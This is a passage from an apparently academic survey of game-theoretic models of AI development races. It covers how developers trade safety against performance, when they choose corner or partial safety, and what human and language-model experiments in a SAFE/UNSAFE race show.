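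A developer that changes its precautions only in small steps can get stuck on such a frontier. At m = 0.2, full safety is the best choice, but a developer whose safety is below about 0.2 gains from each small cut and loses from each small improvement, so it moves step by step to zero safety. At m = 0.3, zero safety is best, but a fully safe developer loses from its first small cuts and may never find out that a large cut would leave it better off.

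Gan's model has a similar trap when AI development is very fast. Gan assumes a takeoff period of 18 months, which is the time full-speed labs need to get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If it lasts only 9 months, each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, so slowing down adds more exposure to danger. When labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, the harm from that extra exposure rises from 2.6% to 6.4% a month, while the benefit of more safety knowledge hardly changes. The first-order condition can still hold at 50%, but Gan finds that this point is a minimum. A lab whose rivals are at 50% does better by slowing almost to a halt or by racing as fast as the model allows.

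A developer with a convex frontier could avoid the low performance that comes with partial safety if it could average the two ends, full safety and no safety. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) show in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that any average of two affordable bundles is also affordable, so shoppers can always average their purchases. An AI company might try to do the same across products by making half of them fully safe and taking no precautions with the rest. If performance and disaster losses both add up across products, the company would have an average safety of 0.5 and an average performance of 0.5, compared with a performance of 0.09 if it made every product half safe.

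Averaging makes a mixed policy less wasteful, but it only moves the company up to the straight line between the two ends, where the argument for corners applies again. Unless m is exactly 0.25, the company would do better to treat all its products the way it treats the better-performing half.

The losses may not add up across products. In *Safety and performance with competing managers*, one developer's disaster is a disaster for everyone, so the chance of avoiding one is found by multiplying the developers' individual chances. The same applies within a company if a single failure would ruin it. If one of its products is certain to be safe and another is certain to fail, its overall safety is 0, not the average of 0.5.

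Averaging over time, by racing in some months and pausing in others, has the same difficulty. Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed between a pause and a full race, and where a firm's plan switches abruptly between the two, they allow averages of both. In their model a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, so pausing in some months cannot make up for a disaster that happens while racing in others.

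## When the form of the payoff matters more than the shape of the tradeoff

In the example race, a developer pays for a disaster separately and keeps its prize. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the disaster destroys the prize, and this is enough to undo the all-or-nothing result. Their frontier is a straight line, yet teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose

s = μ/(en)

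or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in talent and resources usually settle the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners.

| Capability range μ | Enmity e | Safety, two teams | Safety, three teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
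| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the truth about AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would lead to it.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose every team has the same safety level s and one of them cuts its own by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so it gains es whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut lowers the chance that its prize survives by 0.01. The gain, 0.01 × es/μ, equals the loss, 0.01/n, when s = μ/(en). Safety falls as the number of teams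 rises because each team wins less often, and so benefits less often from the safety of its own system.

Because safety multiplies the value of winning, the gain from cutting it depends on how safe the team already is. Winning is worth twice as much at a safety level of 0.8 as at 0.4, so a small cut brings twice the gain, while the loss is the same at both levels. Teams therefore have a reason to cut safety when it is high, but to stop before it reaches zero.

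The next table compares the two payoffs on the linear frontier. The prize is 20, m is 1 and the rival's safety is 0.5, so developer i's chance of winning is 1 − s_i. In one column, a disaster subtracts 5 from the developer's payoff but leaves it the prize. In the other, a disaster takes away the prize and nothing else, and losing the race is worth zero.

| Safety of i | Chance of winning | Payoff, separate loss | Payoff, prize destroyed |
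| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 15 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If a disaster imposes a loss separate from the prize, the payoff falls in a straight line as safety rises, so the developer drops all its precautions. If a disaster destroys the prize, the payoff is 20 × s × (1 − s), where s is the chance of avoiding disaster and 1 − s is the chance of winning. This payoff is highest at s = 1/2 and zero at either extreme, where the developer is certain to have a disaster or certain to lose the race.

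### How each side's safety depends on the other's

A two-player version uses the example race's winning rule and linear frontier (p = 1 − s), but sets the value of a safe victory to 1. Developer i's payoff is

s_i × P_i + (1 − e) × s_j × (1 − P_i)

where P_i is its chance of winning. The interesting values of m now lie above 0.5, so P_i has to stop at 0% and 100% when a lead is large enough. Between those limits, a small increase in s_i changes the payoff at the rate

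1/2 − 2m × s_i + (2 − e)m × s_j

and i's best choice is the safety level at which this is zero:

s_i = 1/(4m) + (1 − e/2) × s_j

If both developers choose this way, each sets safety at s = 1/(2me), or at full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. With e = 1, safety is 1 at m = 0.5, 0.5 at m = 1, and 0.25 at m = 2.

This is Armstrong and colleagues' formula for two teams, with m equal to 1/μ. The team with the better score always wins in their model, but the outcome looks partly random to both teams because neither knows the capabilities. The wider the range of capabilities, the less likely a small cut in safety is to change the winner.

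The size of the prize doesn't affect safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a larger prize makes winning more attractive and a disaster more costly in the same proportion. In the example race, however, doubling the prize V halves the threshold L/V. A policy of sharing the prize would therefore have different effects in the two models. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends Armstrong and colleagues' model to firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The donations make the prize less valuable to winners and losers alike, which has no effect on safety, but they also narrow the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then acts like one of 0.625, and at m = 1 safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In the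 example race, a developer that placed no value on the donations would treat the same promise as a fall in V from 20 to 10. The threshold would move from 0.25 to 0.5, but safety would still drop abruptly there.

Unlike in the example race, a developer's best choice now depends on its rival's, for two reasons. A safer rival performs worse, so the developer is more likely to win and has more to protect. A safer rival also makes losing less bad, unless enmity is 1, so the developer has less reason to outrun it.

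This dependence magnifies cuts in safety. Suppose e = 1 and m rises from 1 to 1.25. If the rival stayed at 0.5, a developer would reduce its own safety from 0.5 to 0.45. But the rival makes the same cut, so each developer cuts another 0.025, then 0.0125, and so on until both reach 0.4. The total reduction is twice the initial cut. The factor is 2/e in general, so it would be four at e = 0.5. Developers with lower enmity are safer at any given m, but they react more strongly to each other.

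Rivals don't always follow each other like this. In Gan's model, survival multiplies both a lab's expected prize and an enterprise value that the lab keeps even if it loses the contest. When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more labs, each remaining racer's speed also has a larger effect on its odds of winning. Gan finds that rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the enterprise value, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 0 for two labs, so a single rival always slows down. For three labs it is 3, which is also the ratio in Gan's calibration, so a small act of restraint there gets no response.

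### What developers know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the linear tradeoff between safety and capability and the payoff in which a disaster destroys the prize. They add luck through a logistic rule for who wins, and find that the two competing states choose partial safety under three assumptions about what the states know.

If the states don't know anyone's capability, including their own, luck makes them safer than they would be under Armstrong and colleagues' formula. With μ = 1 and e = 1, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives full safety up to an m of about 2.4. Safety falls to 0.75 at m = 4 and 0.58 at m = 10, and it approaches Armstrong and colleagues' 0.5 as m grows and luck disappears.

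If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states choose more safety. Without luck, a state with capability x and one rival chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), where e is enmity, again up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a state with capability 0.8 chooses 0.4 and one with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1. The weaker state rarely gets to use its own system, so it gives up less by making that system more dangerous.

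If both capabilities are public, the gap between them matters most. For two equally capable states under the logistic rule, balancing winning against losing the prize gives safety s = 2/(me). With e = 0.9, s is 0.44 at m = 5 and 0.22 at m = 10. For unequal states, there is a simple formula only in the limit where the better performer always wins. The leader's safety is then Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in capability, or full safety if the lead exceeds e. The laggard's safety is (1 − e) times the leader's.

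Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.8, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. To overtake, the laggard would have to choose a safety level below 0.05, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.05 to it. Losing is worth (1 − 0.8) × 0.25 = 0.05, so the laggard has no reason to overtake. With this lead, 0.25 is the highest safety level for which that is true. If the leader chose 0.3, the laggard could win at just under 0.1, while losing would be worth only 0.06.

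Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the average risk of disaster in each case. These figures are for two teams with μ = 1:

| Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Both known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public knowledge can reveal that the race is close, which makes both sides cut their precautions, or that it is lopsided, which lets them take more care. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. At μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above 6.

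Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument about information with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it revived a delayed American satellite programme. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers don't try to race them. These cases fit the argument, but they provide little evidence about the frontier, because nobody measured how much performance each state gave up for safety. In a working-paper version of the study, Emery-Xu and colleagues call the linear cost restrictive and cite an earlier paper, co-written by Trager, which found that states choose higher safety when the tradeoff is more concave.

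The results also depend on whose system can cause the disaster. In the basic model, only the winner's can. If enmity is 1 and nobody's capability is known, making the loser's safety count as much as the winner's halves the equilibrium level of safety, unless that level was capped at 1. A state still bears the whole loss of performance from its own safety, but part of the benefit now goes to its rival whenever the rival wins.

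### A test for partial safety

A single formula covers both kinds of payoff. Hold the rival's choice fixed and write a developer's payoff as U(s, p), with its performance given by the frontier p = f(s). The slope of the frontier is f′, which is negative, and f″ measures how the slope changes. As the developer moves along the frontier, the second derivative of its payoff is

U_ss + 2U_sp × f′ + U_pp × f′² + U_p × f″

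The subscripts stand for derivatives. In words, the terms are:

- U_ss: how the value of another unit of safety changes as safety increases. If a regulator punishes large risks disproportionately, so that the developer loses 5(1 − s)², this term is −10.
- 2U_sp × f′: whether performance is worth more to a safer developer. It is, if a disaster destroys the prize, and since f′ is negative the term is negative too.
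- U_pp × f′²: whether another unit of performance adds more or less to the payoff than the last one did. With separate losses and the logistic winning rule, the term is positive for a developer that is behind and negative for one that is ahead.
- U_p × f″: the curvature of the frontier, weighted by the value of performance. When performance is valuable, this is negative on a concave frontier, zero on a line and positive on a convex frontier.

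If the sum is negative at every safety level, the payoff has a single peak, and any point that meets the first-order condition is the best choice, though the peak may be at full safety or none. If the sum is positive everywhere, the best choice is either full safety or none. If it is zero everywhere, the payoff is a straight line, and partial safety is no better than the better of those two. If the sum changes sign, one has to compare the payoffs directly.

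In the example race, the first three terms are zero, leaving 20m × f″, so the frontier alone decided the outcome. In the two-player race for a destructible prize worth 1, the linear frontier makes the last term zero, but the sum is −2m because of U_sp.

That effect can produce partial safety even on a convex frontier. For example, if the frontier is √s + √p = 1, with m = 2, e = 1 and a rival whose safety is 0.25, developer i's best reply is also 0.25. This gives it a payoff of 0.125, while full safety and no safety both give it zero. Both developers choosing 0.25 is therefore an equilibrium, although both choosing full safety is another.

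### When any lead wins outright

A concave frontier doesn't guarantee partial safety either. Suppose again that losses are separate, with V = 20 and L = 5, but that even the smallest lead in performance wins the race, while a tie gives each developer an even chance. If neither takes any precautions, each expects a payoff of 20 × 0.5 − 5 = 5.

If one developer raises s from 0 to 0.01 on the quarter circle, its performance falls by only 0.00005, but it then loses for certain. It gives up 10 in expected prize and reduces its disaster losses by 0.05. Full safety would eliminate the whole disaster loss of 5, but the developer's payoff would be 0. No safety on either side is therefore an equilibrium. This result requires only that more safety always means less performance along the frontier.

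No other pair of safety levels is an equilibrium in this race. If the two developers were tied at a higher level, either could win by cutting safety slightly. If one were ahead, it could add a little safety and still win. With a finite m, a developer's first precautions on the quarter circle barely lowered its chance of winning, but here they lower it from 50% to zero. The second-derivative test doesn't apply because the chance of winning jumps at a tie and so has no derivative there.

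Zero safety by both developers stops being an equilibrium if L exceeds half of V, because either one would then prefer to be fully safe and lose the race.

Even if a disaster destroyed the prize, developers who knew they were evenly matched would choose no safety, because the gap Δ, and therefore Δ/e, would be zero. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any lead wins, and teams choose partial safety only because they are unequal or don't know their relative positions.

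### Which disasters destroy the prize

Multiplying the payoff by safety makes sense when a catastrophe would kill everyone or end the winner's control over its own system. But milder disasters can have the same effect on a developer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the example of an accident that society recovers from, but after which governments ban the technology completely, so every firm loses what it was racing for.

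The form of the payoff depends on whether a developer keeps its winnings after a disaster, so lost reputation can belong in either group. A company that loses some customers but keeps its lead has suffered a separate loss. But in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer caught ignoring safety earns nothing, because nobody adopts its products. A developer can also lose its winnings when nobody else is harmed. In the experimental race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a setback caused by a company's own unsafe choices cancels everything that company has earned, including the prize, and leaves its rival's earnings alone.

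Legal liability is usually a loss separate from the prize. A court may order a company to pay damages of 5 while the company keeps a market worth 20. But if the damages exceed what the company owns, it goes bankrupt and loses the prize as well.

Some models combine the two forms. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a catastrophe destroys the prize and also imposes a cost, C, on both states, whichever caused it. Rearranging their payoff shows that this extra cost has the same effect on a state's choice as dividing its enmity by 1 + C, so it makes the states more careful. On the linear frontier with the linear winning rule, m = 2 and an enmity of 1, safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 if C were 1, and to full safety if C were 3.

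Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, seems to find the opposite. Two players decide when to deploy a powerful AI, and the chance that it is safe depends on how long safety research has lasted. A catastrophe hurts both equally. Tan compares the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from letting the rival deploy at that moment instead. The expected catastrophe loss appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so it doesn't discourage either player from deploying first, however large it is.

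The two results concern different decisions. In Tan's comparison, a player that holds back faces the same risk from its rival's system, so restraint doesn't protect it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's precautions make its own system safer, which matters whenever that state wins. A shared loss can therefore affect how carefully a developer builds its system even if it doesn't affect the race to deploy first.

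A private liability doesn't cancel out, because only the player that deploys pays it. Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. By Tan's formula, the players deploy once the AI is worth 1.25, however large the shared loss is. If the player that deploys also faces a private liability of 10 for an unsafe system, the players wait until the AI is worth 3.75. To make them wait as long as a planner who counted both players' losses, the liability would have to be twice the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe.

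Nobody could collect damages after an existential disaster, so Tan proposes that developers post the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that nobody could post enough money to cover global ruin, and considers liability most effective for harms that society survives.

Many disasters would probably take away part of a developer's prize and also cause separate damages. Suppose a disaster in the example race takes away a fifth of any prize the developer has won, on top of the separate loss of 5. On the linear frontier, both developers now stay fully safe up to m = 0.35 instead of 0.25. Their safety then declines continuously, passing 0.375 at m = 0.4 and reaching zero at about 0.44. If a disaster took away half the prize, they would stay fully safe throughout the race's range of m.

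## Safety choices repeated over time, in theory and in experiments

In the race models described so far, each developer sets its safety level once. But a company can slow down one month and speed up the next, so some models let developers choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as possible), with slower development being safer.

If profit and danger both change in proportion to speed, the argument for extreme choices applies at each moment. A developer's payoff from the next day is a fixed amount plus its speed times the net value of a unit of speed. Full speed is best when that value is positive, and a full stop is best when it is negative. The value changes during the race, so a developer may switch back and forth between the two, which engineers call bang-bang control.

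The exception arises when the net value of speed stays at zero for a while. In the example race with the linear frontier, the payoff was flat only at m = 0.25, which would happen only by coincidence. Over time, however, a developer's own choices can keep it at such a point. Imagine a driver behind a snowplough that clears an icy road at 30 km/h, in a car that can do 60. Driving faster saves time at no risk while the car is behind the plough, but the ice ahead of the plough is too dangerous. The driver therefore catches up with the plough and stays behind it at 30, a speed set by the plough rather than by a compromise between hurry and caution.

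Control theorists call such a stretch a singular arc. A driver who could only stop or do 60 would have to switch rapidly between the two to keep pace with the plough. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) notes that a controller restricted to extremes may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time.

### Pacing along a moving safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a constant rate g, which is below 1 and outside the firms' control. There is no risk as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, at a rate that stays the same or rises with the distance above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits, whichever firm is ahead. If a firm pauses above the threshold, its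 system remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

Until a disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate e^(αA_i − βA_j), where A_i and A_j are the two firms' capabilities. The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β how much it loses from its rival's. The same letters stood for returns to compute earlier, but the two uses are unrelated. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are the risk of disaster and the rival's reaction.

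Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait. Once the firms are level, their speed depends on where they are:

| Position of two level firms | Speed of each |
| --- | --- |
| Below the threshold | 1 |
| On the threshold | g |
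| Slightly above it | 0 |
| Far above it | 1 |

Firms far above the threshold race because safety research would take too long, and they would be exposed to the danger while they waited.

To compare the profiles, Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of a race to one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual risk. Two firms that race instead of pacing raise their capabilities faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Pacing is therefore at least as good for both if

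effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

This is also the condition for the pacing profile to be an equilibrium. If it fails, either firm can do better by racing while the other paces. The lone racer faces the same danger as in a joint race, because the more capable firm determines the danger to both. It also earns at least as much as in a joint race, because a slower rival takes away less of its profit.

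A firm that slows down alone gives up more profit growth, the full (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows. If the effective hazard exceeds even (1 − g)α, a leader gains by pacing for a while against a rival that never slows down, so the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium.

In a numerical example, Fudenberg and Koh set α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, and discount future profits at a rate of 3. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

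| Effective hazard | In the numerical case | Which profiles are equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

In this example, the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm that slows down saves 0.9, but it loses 0.5 if its rival slows too and 1 if it slows alone. Pacing forever gives each firm 0.40 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 from racing. But a firm with a small lead cannot get the better outcome alone. If it paced until its rival caught up and the rival kept racing, it would get 0.340.

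The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress damages the other. Within it, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

These strategies depend only on the current capabilities and the threshold. Firms that remember past conduct can also pace while threatening to race forever if one of them stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains pacing under exactly the same condition.

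### Partial restraint in a linear problem

Two firms that pace at g = 1/2 develop at half of full speed for as long as they like. Their restraint is partial even though each firm's problem is linear in its speed at every moment. The reason is similar to that in the example with four precautions, where the best choice was at a kink between two straight pieces. Here the kink is in the danger, which is zero up to the threshold and positive above it.

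The resulting speed is weak evidence of how the firms weigh profit against danger. Suppose g is still 1/2 and the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold. Firms can then sustain pacing at 0.5 if α − β is 1.8 or less, but not if it is higher. If α − β rises from 0.5 to 1.7, their speed along the threshold does not change. A developer on a concave frontier would instead become a little less careful with each increase in pressure. So an intermediate speed, or a pause followed by a resumption, does not by itself show that a company's frontier is concave.

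The firms' starting position can also cause a sudden switch. With the same constant hazard and the other values from the numerical case, two equally capable firms stop and wait if they start up to 0.06 units of capability above the threshold, but race forever if they start further above it.

Faster safety research, meaning a higher g, favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous because the threshold stays closer to the firms, but it also reduces the extra growth from racing, and Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as large as the first. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers one cutoff from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other from 1 to 0.4. Patience also favours pacing when the danger grows with distance from the threshold, because the greatest danger then comes late in a race.

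Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a new system earns profit, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and keep the lead it gains. With the constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most 0.61, where 1 is the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. At that lag, a firm that cheated would be 0.3 units ahead before its rival noticed. If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside AI companies, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten the lag by revealing progress before deployment.

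*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a companion model by the same two economists, assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. Each firm's main decision is when to stop. The best time can be an interior solution, neither immediately nor never, even though at any moment the firm either races or stands still. That time is when the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from developing further. A firm may hold out longer in the hope that its rival stops first. If firms quickly notice when a rival has stopped, holding out wins only a slightly larger lead, so fast monitoring limits how far the race goes.

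### Races made of SAFE and UNSAFE rounds

Other models rule out intermediate choices by assumption. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, and each developer plays either SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. Playing SAFE has a cost, while playing UNSAFE is free and moves a developer forward v times as fast. A developer that always plays UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one that plays UNSAFE in half of its rounds loses everything with probability p/2.

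In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the profits along the way. Two UNSAFE developers share the prize v times as quickly as two SAFE ones, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both are better off playing SAFE if (1 − p)v is less than 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/v. At v = 1.5, the threshold is 0.33.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating their best responses. Suppose opponents are equally likely to be SAFE or UNSAFE. An UNSAFE developer wins the whole prize against a SAFE opponent and half of it against an UNSAFE one, while a SAFE developer wins half against a SAFE opponent and nothing against an UNSAFE one. UNSAFE developers therefore win three times as much on average. They are also faster, so SAFE play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. Between 0.33 and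 0.78, imitation leads the population to UNSAFE play even though everyone would earn more if all were SAFE. The upper threshold rises with more than two developers in a race, because at least one of them is more likely to be UNSAFE and win.

In Han and colleagues' results, the frequency of a strategy is the share of time that the population spends following it. Their calculation assumes that developers try new strategies so rarely that the whole population nearly always follows the same one. If an always-safe strategy has a frequency of 30%, all 100 developers follow it 30% of the time and none of them follows it the rest of the time. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* places the same race on networks and reports the fraction of developers that are UNSAFE. Square grids, where every developer has equally many competitors, hardly change that fraction, while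 networks with a few very well-connected developers reduce it considerably. Every developer in these networks is either always SAFE or always UNSAFE. A safe share of 30% does not mean in either model that a developer takes 30% of the precautions available to it.

A developer can mix the two actions over time, though. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that starts with SAFE and then copies the rival's last move. A developer that follows it can end a race having chosen SAFE in only some rounds.

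### People in a SAFE/UNSAFE race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a version of this race online, each running a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

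The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine. The company that was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the points. A winner could then suffer a setback that wiped out all its points from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Losers kept their points from the rounds and faced no setback.

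The experimenters varied only the maximum risk, setting it at 10%, 60% or 90%. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the analysis excludes the first round and covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Suppose each player must either always play Safe or always play Unsafe. Two Safe players expect 59 points each. If one switched to Unsafe, it would win outright and expect 121.6 points before accounting for the risk of a setback, so switching is worse once the maximum risk exceeds 0.515. Two Unsafe players expect 68 points each before accounting for that risk. If one switched to Safe, it would lose the race and expect only 5.4 points, so switching is better only if the maximum risk exceeds 0.921. Between 0.515 and 0.921, all-Safe and all-Unsafe are both equilibria. Such an overlap could also allow safety to change suddenly in a one-shot race. The 60% and 90% treatments both lie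 in this range.

But the players could change their action every round, and this gives a Safe player a third option. These are the expected points in a nine-round race against a rival who is always Safe:

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 103.0 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 99.4 | 12.2 |

A single Unsafe round is enough to win by half a step, and at a maximum risk of 90% it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. At the two higher risks, a player does much better by playing Unsafe once than by playing Safe every round or Unsafe every round. Accordingly, Fernández Domingos and Han find that Always Safe is never an equilibrium once they add strategies that copy the rival's last move.

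With those strategies included, the equilibria at maximum risks of 10% and 60% consist of players who start Unsafe and stay Unsafe against each other. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start Safe and then copy the rival. Against an always-Unsafe rival, this player stays half a step behind, loses the race and never faces a setback. That earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, whereas being Unsafe from the start would earn an expected 6.8. At a maximum risk of 60%, being Unsafe from the start would earn 27.2.

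### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose Unsafe in 56% of decisions in both treatments. They also preregistered the prediction that attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often people chose Unsafe, but found no significant effect.

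The experimenters added the treatment with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing that people didn't behave as their original model predicted. Participants in this treatment chose Unsafe in 64% of decisions. The difference from the other treatments is modest, and it is hard to interpret because the treatments ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment, 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. The treatments don't differ significantly in regressions that adjust for nationality, sex, age and risk attitude.

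These averages show nothing like a switch between extremes. *Humans Are More Diverse* does report such a switch in an evolutionary version of the game in which players reliably copy whoever earns more, with Unsafe shares of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han get closer to the human figures by making imitation depend only weakly on earnings and having players switch strategies at random more often. The closer fit shows how much noise the model needs to match the data, but it is weak evidence that people were following the model's strategies.

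The other findings come from analyses that the experimenters had not planned. Participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. In a regression that allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the estimated link is less than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance. A player's early choices also affect how the rival responds, so neither estimate isolates the effect of a single move.

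The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to choose Unsafe, has weaker support. The relationship is clearest after rounds in which both players chose Safe, but even then it is significant only when the analysis accounts for how each player opened the race (p = 0.048). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated relationship reverses, and players who are further ahead are more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position also partly reflects past behaviour, because people who often choose Unsafe tend to get ahead.

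### Language models in the same race

For *Humans Are More Diverse*, a team that includes both experimenters ran seven language models through the two-player race. Each model supplied 60 players, 20 at each risk level, and the team compared their first five rounds with those of 340 people. Five of the models chose Unsafe at these rates, shown with the human rates from the second round on:

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
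| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22% and 33% of their first five rounds overall. Opus 5 came closest to the all-or-nothing pattern. Its 33% is an average across risk levels, and it chose Unsafe in practically every decision at low risk and practically none at high risk.

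Players run by the same model tended to behave alike. The team sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's players fitted three mostly Safe patterns and all of Opus 5's fitted two. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, with about half of its players fitting none of the patterns. Its average was close to the human average, but it reacted to rivals differently. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a person's next choice, but the worst of the five predictors tested for GPT-5.4-nano.

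It is unclear how far any of this reflects strategy. The team tested in detail whether one model understood the game, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. This shows that a model can make valid moves without keeping track of the race, though the seven models may not have had the same trouble.

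Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious also raised the models' Unsafe rates by 50 to 98 percentage points, with the rules unchanged. An extreme policy in a model may therefore depend more on the task's description than on its payoffs. People's risk attitudes in the gambling task were almost unrelated to how they played.

The team also ran races among three to five copies of a model. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With a risk-seeking description, it chose Unsafe in 50% of decisions when last and 63% when leading. The team suspects this reversal occurred because players who choose Unsafe tend to move into the lead, but the design cannot separate that effect from a real response to being ahead.

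### What two actions can reveal about a tradeoff

Players have only two choices in each round, like the states in Roussel and colleagues' model, which can only pause or race. An extreme choice in a single round is therefore not evidence of a corner solution. The share of Safe rounds over a whole race is a better measure of partial safety, but the experimenters made the tradeoff behind that share linear. In a race of a given length, every Safe round gives up half a step and removes the same amount of setback risk. Players' behaviour therefore cannot show whether real developers must give up more capability for each further gain in safety.

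The mixing therefore cannot come from a concave frontier. Some of it could be strategic, because a setback destroys the prize and a lead of half a step wins it, so one Unsafe round can beat choosing Safe or Unsafe in every round. Some could be imitation of the rival, or confusion. Participants did mix, since their individual Unsafe rates covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The 56% average alone would not show this, because it could also mean that 56% of them chose Unsafe in every round and the rest never did.

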